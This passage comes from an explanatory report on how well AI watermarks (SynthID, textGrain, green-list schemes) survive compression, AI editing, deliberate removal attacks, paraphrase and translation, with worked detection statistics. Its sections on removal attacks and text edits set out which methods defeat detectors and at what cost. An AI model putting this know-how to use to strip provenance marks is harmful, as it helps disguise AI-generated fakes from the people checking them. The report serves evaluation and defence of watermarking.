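So the decoder would recover the whole payload from only about 53% of images.

Detection needs much less. Suppose a detector knows which 136 bits to expect, and that an unmarked image produces bits like coin tosses. Finding 87 of them in place, or 64%, would then be enough to call the image marked at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Tracing without error correction needs all 136. (SynthID-O normally uses a separate detection score, which does better than counting bits.)

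Applying the same formula to SynthID-O's average bit accuracy of 99.59% gives complete recovery for about 57% of images. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, which could be badly wrong. If 99.2% of images were decoded perfectly and the other 0.8% were damaged so badly that the decoder's output was random, average bit accuracy would still be 99.59%, but about 99% of payloads would be recovered. Code accuracy directly measures the share of payloads recovered whole, but Gowal and colleagues' table of payload results gives only bit accuracy.

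Under the harshest combinations of transformations, the decoder read 89.46% of SynthID's payload bits correctly. If all the errors came from images on which it was guessing, about 21% of the images would be in that state and the other 79% would be read perfectly. But a detector that relied only on counting correct payload bits still recognised about 92% of the marked images. It would have missed nearly all the images on which the decoder was guessing, so those can make up only about 8% of the total. Many of the errors must therefore be in images whose watermark was still recognisable. An investigator could show that these images came from a system using SynthID, but might not be able to read the account or model identifier without error correction.

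Error correction can repair much of this damage, but the extra bits it needs leave less room for the message. A standard code from the BCH family stores a 64-bit message in 127 bits and can repair up to ten errors. If errors are independent, it would almost never fail at 99% bit accuracy. At 89.46%, an average of 13 bits would be wrong, and the decoder would recover the message only about one time in five. A shorter message would leave more room for redundancy. A few bits are enough to identify which of a provider's models made an image, but identifying individual accounts takes many more.

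### What AI editing does to a watermark

People now edit pictures by asking an AI model to remove a stranger from the background or turn summer into winter. They usually aren't trying to remove a watermark, but an attacker can use much the same process to do so deliberately.

Many of these tools use diffusion models. Such a tool compresses the picture into a grid of numbers called a latent, mixes in random noise, removes the noise step by step while following the user's instruction, and converts the result back to pixels. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a watermark can disappear even when the edited picture looks faithful to the original. The model has been trained to remove faint, noise-like patterns, and an invisible watermark is one of these, so the model may not reproduce it in the new image.

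More noise allows a larger edit but does more damage. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the share of the original signal's power that remains after the noise is mixed in, $w$ the trace of the watermark in the latent, and $m$ the number of values in the latent. The strength of the watermark relative to the noise is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\cdot\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{m} .$$

A light edit that keeps 90% of the signal multiplies the watermark's original strength by 9, while a heavy edit that keeps 10% multiplies it by 0.11, a factor 81 times smaller.

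Gu and colleagues combine this with two general results. Nothing the editor does after adding the noise can restore information the noise has destroyed, and no decoder can reliably recover a long message from too little information. For example, if only 10 bits of information about a 100-bit payload remained, even the best decoder would recover the full payload at most 11% of the time.

The argument is less convincing for detection, because the formula gives the watermark's strength per value, while a detector can add up evidence from all the values. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, represents a 512-by-512 image as 16,384 values. Even at an SNR of 0.01, a detector with the exact pattern could distinguish it from noise by almost 13 standard deviations. Noise at that level would not hide the watermark, so most of the loss would have to come from the denoising steps, which the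 mathematics describes much less precisely.

The proof also assumes that everything the editor keeps from the original passes through the noise. Some editors give the model the clean original as a guide, or paste unedited areas back in afterwards, so part of the watermark can avoid the noise. Replacing a small object could leave most of the watermark intact, while redrawing the entire scene in another style probably would not.

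Gu and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They state that the survival rates in their tables are hypothetical, so their paper supports the mechanism but not any particular figure. Google's 30 changes don't answer the question either, because they are conventional edits. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust to weak regeneration models such as variational autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. Diffusion editors also compress and rebuild the image, but they add noise and redraw it as well.

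Developers can train watermarks against AI edits. Gu and colleagues describe VINE, a watermark that was trained against blurs that stand in for these edits. They expect this approach to help with lighter edits but not to prevent heavy ones from removing the watermark. They also suggest placing the watermark in the image's latent representation instead of its pixels, though a heavy edit can overwrite it there too.

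A simpler remedy for large AI edits, which can erase an existing watermark, is for the editing tool to add a new one. The edited image can then be detected again, but the new watermark identifies the editing tool, not the system that made the original. Google Photos has done this since February 2025 for pictures edited with its generative Reimagine feature. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as a change to the colour of a small flower in the background.

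### Audio and video

Gowal and colleagues describe the research on audio and video watermarks as sparse, and suggest this may be because image methods often carry over. Their measurements cover only still images. OpenAI's announcement that it had added SynthID to audio gives no survival rates. Google's image results are weak evidence for either medium, because recordings are damaged in different ways and the detector has different material to work with.

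SynthID watermarks each frame of a video and watermarks the soundtrack separately. As a result, Google's Gemini app can report a watermark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds of a clip but none in the visuals, according to PPC Land. Replacing a video's music may remove the audio watermark without affecting the visual one, while extracting the speech for a podcast discards the visual watermark.

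Video platforms compress each frame much more heavily than a typical photograph is compressed. A 1920 by 1080 stream at 30 frames and 5 million bits per second uses about 0.08 bits per pixel, whereas a good JPEG photograph uses at least one bit per pixel. Video codecs reach this low rate partly by storing only the differences between frames and dropping faint detail, which is what a watermark consists of.

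But a video gives the detector many frames to combine. Suppose compression weakens the watermark until it stands out from the noise by only half a standard deviation in each frame. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector using one frame would find the watermark about 0.5% of the time. A detector combining 100 frames with independent noise would find it about 97% of the time. Real codecs carry damage over from one frame to the next, so the gain would be smaller, but a long clip should still be easier to check than a short one.

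More frames also mean more chances for a false alarm. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If a detector tested each frame separately at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with independent errors, it would flag at least one frame in 26% of unmarked clips. The false positive rate for video therefore has to apply to the whole clip. Likewise, if a tool searches a long recording for short marked passages, its rate has to apply to the whole recording.

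Changing the frame rate should do limited damage to a watermark that is complete in every frame. Dropping half the frames leaves the others unchanged. Software that increases the frame rate adds new frames between the existing ones, and these may contain a blurred mixture of two watermarks or none. A scheme that spreads its pattern over time would be more vulnerable, because the detector would first have to determine the new timing.

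The natural place to hide an audio watermark is in sounds that listeners are unlikely to notice, but formats such as MP3 discard such sounds to save space. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and capturing it with a phone adds echoes and background noise, and can change the timing slightly. Neural codecs may be the hardest case because they resemble AI image editing. They convert speech into a compact code and rebuild it with a trained network, which can reproduce the words and the voice convincingly without reproducing the watermark.

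To measure how often these watermarks survive on real platforms, researchers would need to upload marked clips, download the copies that viewers receive, and run the detector on both, along with unmarked clips for comparison. The Washington Post ran a similar test for metadata by uploading a Sora video to eight platforms. Outsiders can't yet test for watermarks in OpenAI's videos with the company's own checker because it accepts only still images and audio, according to the European Broadcasting Union.

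## Do media watermarks survive someone who wants them gone?

Media watermarks often don't survive deliberate removal. Researchers who attacked image watermarks without access to the detector report removing most of them with little visible change to the pictures. The evidence on SynthID, Google's watermark, is thinner. One university team reports defeating it about four times in five, and Google rejects a separate claim by an independent developer. Google says it aims to make removal difficult, not impossible. People who run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can leave the watermark out.

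### What the attacker knows and can do

A removal rate depends on what the attacker has access to, which security researchers call the threat model. A white-box attacker has the watermarking networks, including their trained parameters (weights), and can calculate how the decoder will respond to any change. A black-box attacker can only use the service from outside. Some attackers fall in between because they have a secret key, or copies of the same image with and without the watermark. These pairs especially help against a watermark added to finished images, as SynthID is, because the difference between the two copies is the watermark.

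The number of people who hold such pairs depends on how a company deploys its watermark. If it marks only its own output, the pairs stay inside the company, as Gowal and colleagues point out. If it offers watermarking as a service, its customers have them too. PPC Land lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs among the companies that have adopted SynthID. If the company publishes its encoder, anyone can make pairs.

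Black-box attackers who can query the detector can keep trying until an attack works, while those who can't have to guess whether it has. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 23% of the time, and sixty would do so 95% of the time. The public can now easily check files for SynthID through Gemini, Search and Chrome, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page. People had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, according to PPC Land, months before Google opened its dedicated detector to everyone.

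Attackers can also accept visible flaws, which providers cannot. Someone passing off a picture as a blurry phone photo can tolerate much more damage than someone selling it as stock photography.

A formula can combine these conditions. Let $K$ be the attacker's access, $A(K)$ the attacks which that access makes possible, and $q$ the largest loss of quality the attacker will accept. If $x$ is a marked image, $s$ the detector's score and $\kappa$ its threshold, the best removal rate the attacker can achieve is roughly

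$$R(K,q)=\max_{a\in A(K),\ d(x,a(x))\le q} P\big(s(a(x))\le\kappa\big),$$

where $d$ measures the visible difference between the image before and after the attack.

More access, or a larger $q$, gives the attacker more options and takes none away, so $R$ can only rise or stay the same. A watermark that resists white-box attackers should therefore resist weaker ones too, and an attack that works without access will also work for someone who has it. But a watermark that has withstood every outside attack may fail once someone obtains the decoder. Two black-box results may not be comparable if one attacker had many queries and little computing power and the other had few queries and a lot of computing power. Researchers can test only the attacks they have thought of, so even a careful test gives only a lower bound on $R$.

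### The main kinds of attack

Distortion attacks apply more and more ordinary edits until the detector fails. Regeneration attacks redraw the picture with another generative model, which can remove the watermark just as ordinary AI editing does. Disruption attacks damage the parts of the image data most likely to hold an invisible but durable watermark. Adversarial attacks calculate small changes that make the decoder give the wrong answer. Surrogate attacks calculate such changes against an imitation of the decoder, in the hope that they will also work on the real one. Extraction attacks try to learn the watermark's pattern, its secret key or the network itself from what the provider makes public.

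Distortion, regeneration and disruption attacks can work without knowledge of the watermark, so keeping the design secret offers little protection against them. Secrecy helps more against adversarial attacks, which are most effective when the attacker has the real decoder.

### What attackers have achieved since 2023

Researchers defeated watermarks soon after AI companies began promoting them. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* reports that researchers at the University of Maryland broke every AI watermark they tested in 2023.

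In 2024, researchers tried to make such tests easier to compare. WAVES, a benchmark by An and colleagues, scored attacks by how much they reduced both detection and image quality. Gowal and colleagues later criticised it for leaving out several kinds of noise. The 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference also hosted a removal contest, Erasing the Invisible. Attackers knew which watermarking method they faced in one track but not in the other, which is closer to the position of someone attacking a commercial system. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality.

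A Canadian team tested an attack on commercial watermarking systems and presented the work in 2025. The attack requires no knowledge of the watermark and works without querying the detector. According to University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, it worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those using SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. A United Nations University article on the study says the best detection rate among the watermarks tested was 43% after the attack, and the rate for SynthID fell from 100% to around 21%. Andre Kassis, the lead author, told paNOW, a Canadian news site, that the resulting image is "visually identical" to the marked one.

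The University of Waterloo concludes that anyone can remove any AI image watermark. The measurements don't go that far, since about a fifth of the SynthID watermarks survived. The broader claim rests on an argument about design. A watermark has to be invisible and also has to survive cropping and shrinking, and the researchers argue that this leaves only one part of the image data in which to put it. The argument helps to explain why one attack worked on such different systems, but it doesn't show that the attack will succeed on every image. (Whether anyone can prove that removal is always possible is a separate, theoretical question.)

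United Nations University makes a different mistake when it says that any detection rate below 50% is no better than chance. A coin toss would flag half of the unmarked images too. If a detector flags 21% of attacked images and only 0.1% of unmarked ones, a flag is still strong evidence that an image was watermarked. In a collection where one image in ten has been attacked and the rest are unmarked, the detector would miss 79% of the attacked images, but about 96% of its flags would be correct.

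Which of these matters more depends on how many images the attacker needs to get past the detector. Someone with a single fake to spread would have a 79% chance of escaping detection, but someone who attacked ten images would have only about a 9% chance of getting all ten through, assuming the failures were independent.

The SynthID result is awkward for Google because Gowal and colleagues say they concentrated on attackers with limited information and computing power. The Waterloo attack needs almost no information and takes at most two minutes per image on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). However, the 21% applies to the version of SynthID the team tested, and a later decoder might catch some of the images that escaped.

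Academic watermarks have continued to do badly. In their survey of the field, Cao and colleagues cite nine recent studies of weaknesses in image watermarks and conclude that many methods resist only basic distortions.

In *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested nine audio watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of removal attack, and none withstood all of them. A scheme could fail this test because of a single attack that also ruins the recording, but an attacker needs only one method that removes the watermark and leaves the speech usable.

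Video should be harder to attack than a single image, at least when every frame carries its own watermark, as with SynthID. One GPU would need up to ten hours to attack a ten-second clip of 300 frames if each frame took as long as a still image did in the Waterloo study. If the attack failed on 21% of frames, 63 of them would still test as marked, compared with an average of 0.3 in an unmarked clip at a false positive rate of 0.1% per frame. A detector that analysed the whole clip would easily pick up the difference. But neighbouring frames are so similar that an attack that works on one will probably work on the next, so video's advantage is likely to be smaller than these figures suggest.

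### The 2026 dispute over SynthID

In spring 2026, a software developer published code and an article claiming to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark. The developer said it was possible, without access to Google's internal systems, to strip the watermark from generated images and to insert it into other pictures. Inserting the watermark is a form of forgery, which raises different problems from removal.

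Weatherbed (2026) covered the dispute for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* Google's spokesperson told her, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Because of the word "systematically", the denial would still be true if the tool worked on some images.

The developer also conceded that the tool could not delete the watermark entirely and could at best stop the decoder from reading it. That may make no practical difference to a viewer if the image then tests as unmarked. If the detector returns no verdict, the viewer at least has a reason to be careful.

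The developer's published measurements are good evidence that the project's changes to images are hard to see, but much weaker evidence that they stop detectors from finding the watermark. According to PPC Land, the project reported a 91% drop in one measure of the watermark's signal. This isn't a detection rate. The drop needed to defeat a detector depends on how far the original signal exceeded the level the detector needs, so 91% could be more than enough or too little. The reported image quality was 43 decibels on a standard scale called PSNR, which means a typical change of about 1.8 brightness levels out of 255, too small for most people to notice.

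Outsiders established very little about whether the tool worked. Weatherbed had not tried it and said she could not vouch for it, but judged that SynthID had not been broken so thoroughly that unskilled people could download something and remove the watermark. Neural Notes, an Australian business column, took the threat more seriously, saying the developer might have found a fatal flaw. In September, PPC Land reported that the claims still rested on the developer's own measurements and that nobody had independently replicated them. It also said that Google had not published a response, although Google had already denied the claims to The Verge. In July, the headline of Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) supported Google only on how difficult the watermark is to break.

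A fairly small experiment could answer the main question. Testers would run Google's detector on a few hundred marked images before and after the attack, and on unmarked images put through the same changes. If the detector still recognised all of 300 attacked images, testers could be fairly confident that the attack tool would make it miss the watermark in no more than about 1% of similar images. In April, outsiders needed some form of access to Google's detector to do this, and since October anyone has had that access.

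### How providers try to make removal harder

The main defence is to train the watermark against attacks. Ordinary training prepares a watermark for average damage, whereas adversarial training prepares it for the worst that an attacker can do. In the notation used earlier for the encoder $f$, the decoder $g$ and the penalty $\ell$ for a wrong answer, the part of the goal that concerns removal becomes

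$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ \ell\big(g(a(f(x))),+1\big)\Big].$$

In each round, a program searches for the permitted change $a$ that most disrupts the current decoder, then adjusts the networks to withstand it. The adjusted networks have new weak points, so the program searches again. This takes a great deal of computing and covers only the set of attacks $A$ that the developers chose. Gowal and colleagues call the worst-case problem largely unsolved, and say that defending against many kinds of attack at once either reduces performance or requires a more visible watermark. They also report that attempts to detect and filter out attacked images have proved ineffective.

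If a provider stamped the same pattern on every image, anyone who worked out that pattern could subtract it from all of them. Gowal and colleagues therefore trained SynthID to produce watermarks that depend on the image and don't work when transferred to another. This is hard to reconcile with the developer's claim to have found a common pattern, but it doesn't rule the claim out, because watermarks can vary with the image and still share some features.

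Random variation in the watermark also helps, but only between different pictures. If a service produced the same picture twice with two different watermarks, someone could compare the copies and learn something about both watermarks. Gowal and colleagues therefore want identical requests with identical random settings to produce identical marked images. For pictures that are similar but not identical, they want the watermarks to differ so that nobody can predict the next one.

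Providers can also limit how often someone may query the detector. In the earlier example, cutting the attempts from sixty to five reduced the attacker's chance of success from 95% to 23%. But a limit is hard to enforce against someone with many accounts, and it conflicts with making the detector widely available. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that the detector handles more than a million requests a day across Google's services, so an attacker who made a thousand of them would account for less than 0.1% of the traffic. Query limits also don't stop attacks like Waterloo's, which don't use the detector. The detector can also indicate which regions of a partly edited image carry the watermark, which is useful to a journalist but gives an attacker more information than a yes or no would.

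A provider can update its decoder but not the images already in circulation, so flaws in the encoder last longer. If the encoder's patterns are easy to extract, every image it has marked keeps that weakness. Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritize threats that only the encoder can address.

They write that perfect security is impossible, and that their main goal is to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale". The developer who claimed to have broken SynthID described its purpose similarly, as making misuse hard enough that most people don't bother.

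At two minutes per image and an assumed GPU price of $2 an hour, removing a watermark with the Waterloo attack costs about seven cents. A million images would cost about $67,000 and take one GPU nearly four years, or a thousand GPUs less than two days. That might deter a low-budget spammer, but not a well-funded campaign or someone with a single image. Removal also takes little skill once someone releases a working program, as the Waterloo team did. But providers can study a published attack and train against it, so a public tool may lose its effect sooner than a private one.

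Many people who spread fakes don't try to remove the watermark. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported on a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, who had gone into hospital in June. The SynthID watermark was still detectable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared it on several platforms. Whoever made the image either didn't know about the watermark or didn't bother to remove it. But one case can't show how common this is, because a hoax with its watermark removed would not have produced a similar news story.

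Two experts quoted by TRAILS disagreed in 2023 about whether such partial success is worth the effort. Tom Goldstein accepted that sophisticated people will always evade detection, but saw watermarking as harm reduction because it catches less capable ones. Soheil Feizi doubted that watermarks were a good use of companies' resources and suggested that people might have to get used to no reliable way of flagging AI-generated images. The McConnell case supports Goldstein, since a watermark that a determined person could probably have removed still exposed the fake. Feizi's doubts apply more to uses in which one undetected image does serious harm.

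### Why open-weight models are harder

All these defences assume that the provider runs the generator and adds the watermark before anyone receives the image. With an open-weight model, users can run the generator on their own computers and skip the watermark if it is a separate step at the end. They can also skip it if it relies on software that steers the image as it forms, as Luminark does, because they control that software too. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce marked images by default. Users can still undo this by changing the weights, but that takes more work.

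Publishing a watermark's decoder makes the watermark so easy to remove that Gowal and colleagues treat removal as a less relevant threat than forgery. Publishing the networks for one version can also endanger a secret version from the same family, because attackers can use the open one as a realistic stand-in.

Unmarked generators limit what even a perfect watermark could achieve. If a share $u$ of deceptive images comes from unmarked models, and the detector recognises a share $r$ of the rest, it finds $(1-u)r$ of all deceptive images. If $u$ is 30%, $r$ is 95% and all the misses are due to removal, the detector finds 66.5%. Making the watermark impossible to remove would raise this to 70% if nobody changed their behaviour. But if everyone who would have removed the watermark switched to an unmarked model, the total would stay at 66.5%.

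How many people would switch to unmarked models depends on how good those models are and how much skill and hardware they require. For anyone who already has a suitable one, generating an image without a watermark is easier than removing the watermark from someone else's image, and making watermarks more robust doesn't change that.

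## Do text watermarks survive editing, paraphrase and translation?

A text watermark survives copying, and in a long passage it can survive light editing. Paraphrase, translation and mixing with other writing often leave too little of it to detect. Short or highly predictable text, such as a factual answer or a few lines of code, may carry too little signal even before it is edited. Google and Anthropic already watermark their models' text, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would do so in the EU.

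### What happens to metadata when someone copies text

An AI system that produces a PDF can attach a manifest to the file, but pasting a paragraph from that PDF into an email copies only the characters, and perhaps their formatting, without the manifest. An answer copied from a chat window may never have been in a file that could carry a manifest.

A study from the European Commission (2026) sorts the techniques for identifying AI text into watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and the detection of unmarked text. Invisible characters between the words would survive pasting, but any program that tidies text can delete them all. The watermarks that large providers now use depend on which words the model chooses, so they last as long as the words do, even if someone copies the text out by hand.

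### Counting green words

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each choice, then slightly raises the probabilities of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so the method doesn't favour the same words throughout the text.

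Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens and the green lists contain a share $g$ of the vocabulary. In unmarked text, each token is green with probability about $g$, like a toss of a weighted coin. The number of green tokens, $G$, then averages $gT$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Tg(1-g)}$. The detector measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that average:

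$$z=\frac{G-gT}{\sqrt{T\,g\,(1-g)}} .$$

With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000, assuming that tokens are independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption because the same words produce the same lists each time, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

Suppose that $g=0.5$ and that the watermark makes 70% of the tokens green. A 200-token text then has about 140 green tokens, 40 more than expected without a watermark. The standard deviation is 7.07, so $z$ is 5.7. If a paraphrase randomises 60% of the tokens, half of those will be green on average, and the overall green share falls to $0.4\times70\%+0.6\times50\%=58\%$. The table shows how paraphrasing marked text or pasting it into a longer document affects the test.

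| Text | Expected green tokens | Expected z | Chance of passing a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 140 | 5.7 | 96% |
| 200 tokens, paraphrased | 116 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 1,000 tokens, paraphrased | 580 | 5.1 | 85% |
| 200 marked tokens pasted into 800 unmarked ones | 540 | 2.5 | 7% |

The same paraphrase almost always prevents detection in the short text but usually doesn't in the long one. If a share $r$ of the $T$ tokens keeps its watermark, the expected $z$ in this example is $0.4\,r\sqrt{T}$, so reaching 4 takes $100/r^2$ tokens. That is 100 tokens when the whole watermark is intact, 625 when 40% survives, and 10,000 when 10% survives.

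Lowering the detection threshold also helps, but it causes more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch about 47% of the paraphrased 200-token texts instead of 4%. A claim that paraphrasing removes a text watermark is therefore incomplete without the text length and the false positive rate.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Unlike green lists, which change the model's probabilities, Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID-Text, can leave them unchanged (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*). At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and a likely token may be drawn more than once. The software then uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each distinct token a pseudorandom score for every round of a knockout tournament.

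For example, eight candidates with scores of 0 or 1 form four pairs in the first round. The higher-scoring candidate in each pair advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The candidate left after three rounds becomes the next token. Because the scores are effectively random, they favor no word when averaged over many keys, so a single response is as likely as it would have been without the watermark.

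The winners nevertheless have higher scores than chance would give them. Let $c$ be the chance that two draws produce the same word. Two different words have a 75% chance of including at least one with a score of 1, while a word that meets itself has only a 50% chance. In a tournament with one round, the winner's average score is therefore

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14(1-c),\qquad c=\sum_w p_w^2 ,$$

where $p_w$ is the model's probability for word $w$. This gives 0.625 for an even choice between two words, and 0.505 if one of them has a probability of 99%. The detector recomputes the scores for all the tokens in a text and averages them, and unmarked text should come out near 0.5.

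The simplest way to read Google's text watermark is averaging. Omidi, Dong and Wang report in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (ICLR 2026) that a black-box attacker can defeat detection by exploiting a weakness in averaging. Google's open-source release also includes a trained detector. The published scheme carries no payload.

### When the model has little choice

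Both methods depend on the model having a real choice between tokens. Entropy measures that choice, and is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. Suppose two candidate tokens are on opposite lists, and the green-list software multiplies the weight of the green one by 7/3. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the model now picks the green one 70% of the time. If one started with a probability of 99%, the model picks the green one only 50.9% of the time, averaged over which of the two is green. Text made entirely of such lopsided choices would need about 46,000 tokens to reach an expected $z$ of 4, compared with 100 tokens for even choices.

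Facts and code contain many of these near-certain choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, says that code generally has less watermarking than other text, although comments within the code leave more freedom. Proofread text also has little watermarking, because the model chooses only the few words it corrects.

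Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, and set the false positive rate at 1%. On unedited prose, the averaging detector detected 39% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. On code, it stayed near chance at every length. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told those pairs apart. Code answers also tended to be short, and on one model fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

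OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, its text watermark, gave higher figures. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, also at a target false positive rate of 1%. (Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words, the same length used in a rule for text in the European code.) Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". The two sets of tests used different models, subjects and detectors, so the higher figures don't show that textGrain is the better watermark. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison.

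In both sets of results, extra length improved detection less than the formula predicts. If every text carried an equally strong signal, doubling the length would have raised detection from 39% to about 72% in the first case and from 80% to 98% in the second. The signal probably varied because the model had more choice of words in some texts than in others. When text is predictable, extra tokens add little evidence.

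### Changing individual words

In SynthID-Text, replacing a word also scrambles the watermark scores of the next few tokens, because each token's score depends partly on the tokens before it. If it depends on the previous four, a token keeps its original score only when it and those four are all unchanged. Randomly changing a share $e$ of the tokens then leaves $(1-e)^5$ of the scores intact, or 59% after changing one token in ten and 24% after changing one in four. Some green-list schemes avoid this by using the same list for every token. Nemecek and colleagues note that a fixed list is more robust to editing but easier to reverse-engineer.

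*Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested both kinds on texts written from 100 prompts. The edits required no key or detector access and took about three to six minutes per text on a consumer graphics card. The averages below show how close each edit brought the marked text to unmarked text. Similarity to the original is an automatic score for closeness of meaning, so a 10% fall does not mean that 10% of the meaning has gone.

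| Edit | Fixed green list, average z | SynthID-Text, average score | Fall in similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.563 | – |
| Words swapped in order | 7.31 | 0.512 | 8–10% |
| Words deleted | 6.08 | 0.514 | 9–11% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 5.46 | 0.510 | 10–11% |
| Back-translation | 6.03–6.46 | 0.526–0.530 | 4–7% |
| Stronger neural paraphrase | 0.93 | 0.538 | 13% |
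| Unmarked text, for comparison | −0.52 | 0.501 | – |

Swapping the positions of words barely affected the fixed green list, because a green word is still green wherever it appears. The same swapping lowered SynthID-Text's average most of the way to the level of unmarked text. Replacing words with synonyms did slightly more damage, but it also made the writing much worse, raising the number of grammatical errors from two or three per text to between 24 and 31.

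Ng and colleagues report much lower removal rates than these averages suggest, only 9% for word swaps and 11% for synonym substitutions against SynthID-Text. But they count the watermark as removed only if the average score falls below 0.5, and about half of unmarked texts score above 0.5 and would also count as watermarked. A usable detector needs a higher threshold and would miss many more of the edited texts.

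Ng and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, but the averages and spreads of their scores allow a rough estimate. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold of about 0.522 would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It would catch 99% of the unedited SynthID-Text samples, but only about 10–20% of samples with swapped, deleted or replaced words. They describe the texts only as sufficiently long, so the estimate can't be tied to a particular length.

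The headline result in Rijo's article supports the same conclusion. Detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. If the edits had removed only a quarter of the signal, detection would have stayed at about 50% or more, judging by the rates for unedited passages of 200 or 400 tokens. textGrain also uses the preceding tokens, so changing one word can weaken the signal in the words after it, which could explain much of the difference. Anthropic's statement that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely" can be true even when detection fails.

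Ng and colleagues also tested a watermark that hides in the text a cryptographic signature that anyone can check without a secret key. Every kind of edit they tested removed it from every text. The signature has some error correction, but it depends on the exact tokens, much as a hard binding depends on the exact data in a file.

### Paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing was by far the most damaging edit for the fixed green list. After the stronger of two neural paraphrasers had rewritten the texts, the highest $z$ was 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed all of them, although the reported removal rate was only 23%. The paraphrased texts had almost no grammatical errors and were only slightly less similar to the originals than the texts with synonyms swapped in.

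The effect on SynthID-Text is harder to judge because the scores after this paraphrase varied about four times as much as those of unmarked text. One possible reason is that the paraphraser shortened the texts, which would make their average scores less stable and the watermark harder to detect at any given false positive rate.

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing, copy-and-paste changes and back-translation can all significantly weaken SynthID-Text's detectability. A program that claimed to remove Claude's watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, although, according to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody had published evidence that it worked.

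Back-translation (translating a text into another language and then back) damaged the fixed green list watermark less than paraphrasing did, and damaged SynthID-Text less than word-level edits did. By the same rough estimate as before, 60–70% of the SynthID-Text samples would still be detectable at a 1% false positive rate. Machine translation of ordinary sentences often restores much of the original wording, and runs of unchanged words keep their scores.

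Translation in one direction replaces nearly every word, and Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the watermark doesn't survive it. A translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose the new words, whether Claude or a person wrote the original.

A provider can watermark text without altering the sampling by instructing the model to follow a hidden pattern as it writes. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests three such patterns using AUC, the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guesswork. AUC was at least 0.993 before any attack and 0.80–0.87 after three rounds of paraphrase.

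These numbers look better than they are. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80–0.87 means detecting only about 12–24% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Back-translation left an AUC of 0.93–0.98, or about 41–71% by the same conversion. The pattern that suffered most when a model summarised the text and expanded it again fell to 0.60, which is close to useless. (There is also a theoretical argument that repeated rewriting can remove any watermark that preserves quality.)

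### Mixing marked text with other writing

Pasting marked text into a longer document leaves the marked tokens intact, but the unmarked tokens around them add noise. In the earlier example, 200 marked tokens gave a $z$ of 5.7 alone but 2.5 when mixed with 800 unmarked ones.

A detector can recover some of this by scoring each 200-token stretch separately, but the false positive rate has to apply to the whole document, as it does with a long recording. With 801 overlapping stretches, keeping that rate at one in 30,000 would require a threshold of about 5.4 for each stretch. The detector would then find the pasted passage more than 60% of the time, compared with 7% when it scores the document as a whole. It wouldn't know the passage's length in advance, however, and trying several lengths would require a still higher threshold. The watermark is harder to detect if a person rewrites every other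 sentence than if they paste in a marked passage, because no long stretch is fully marked.

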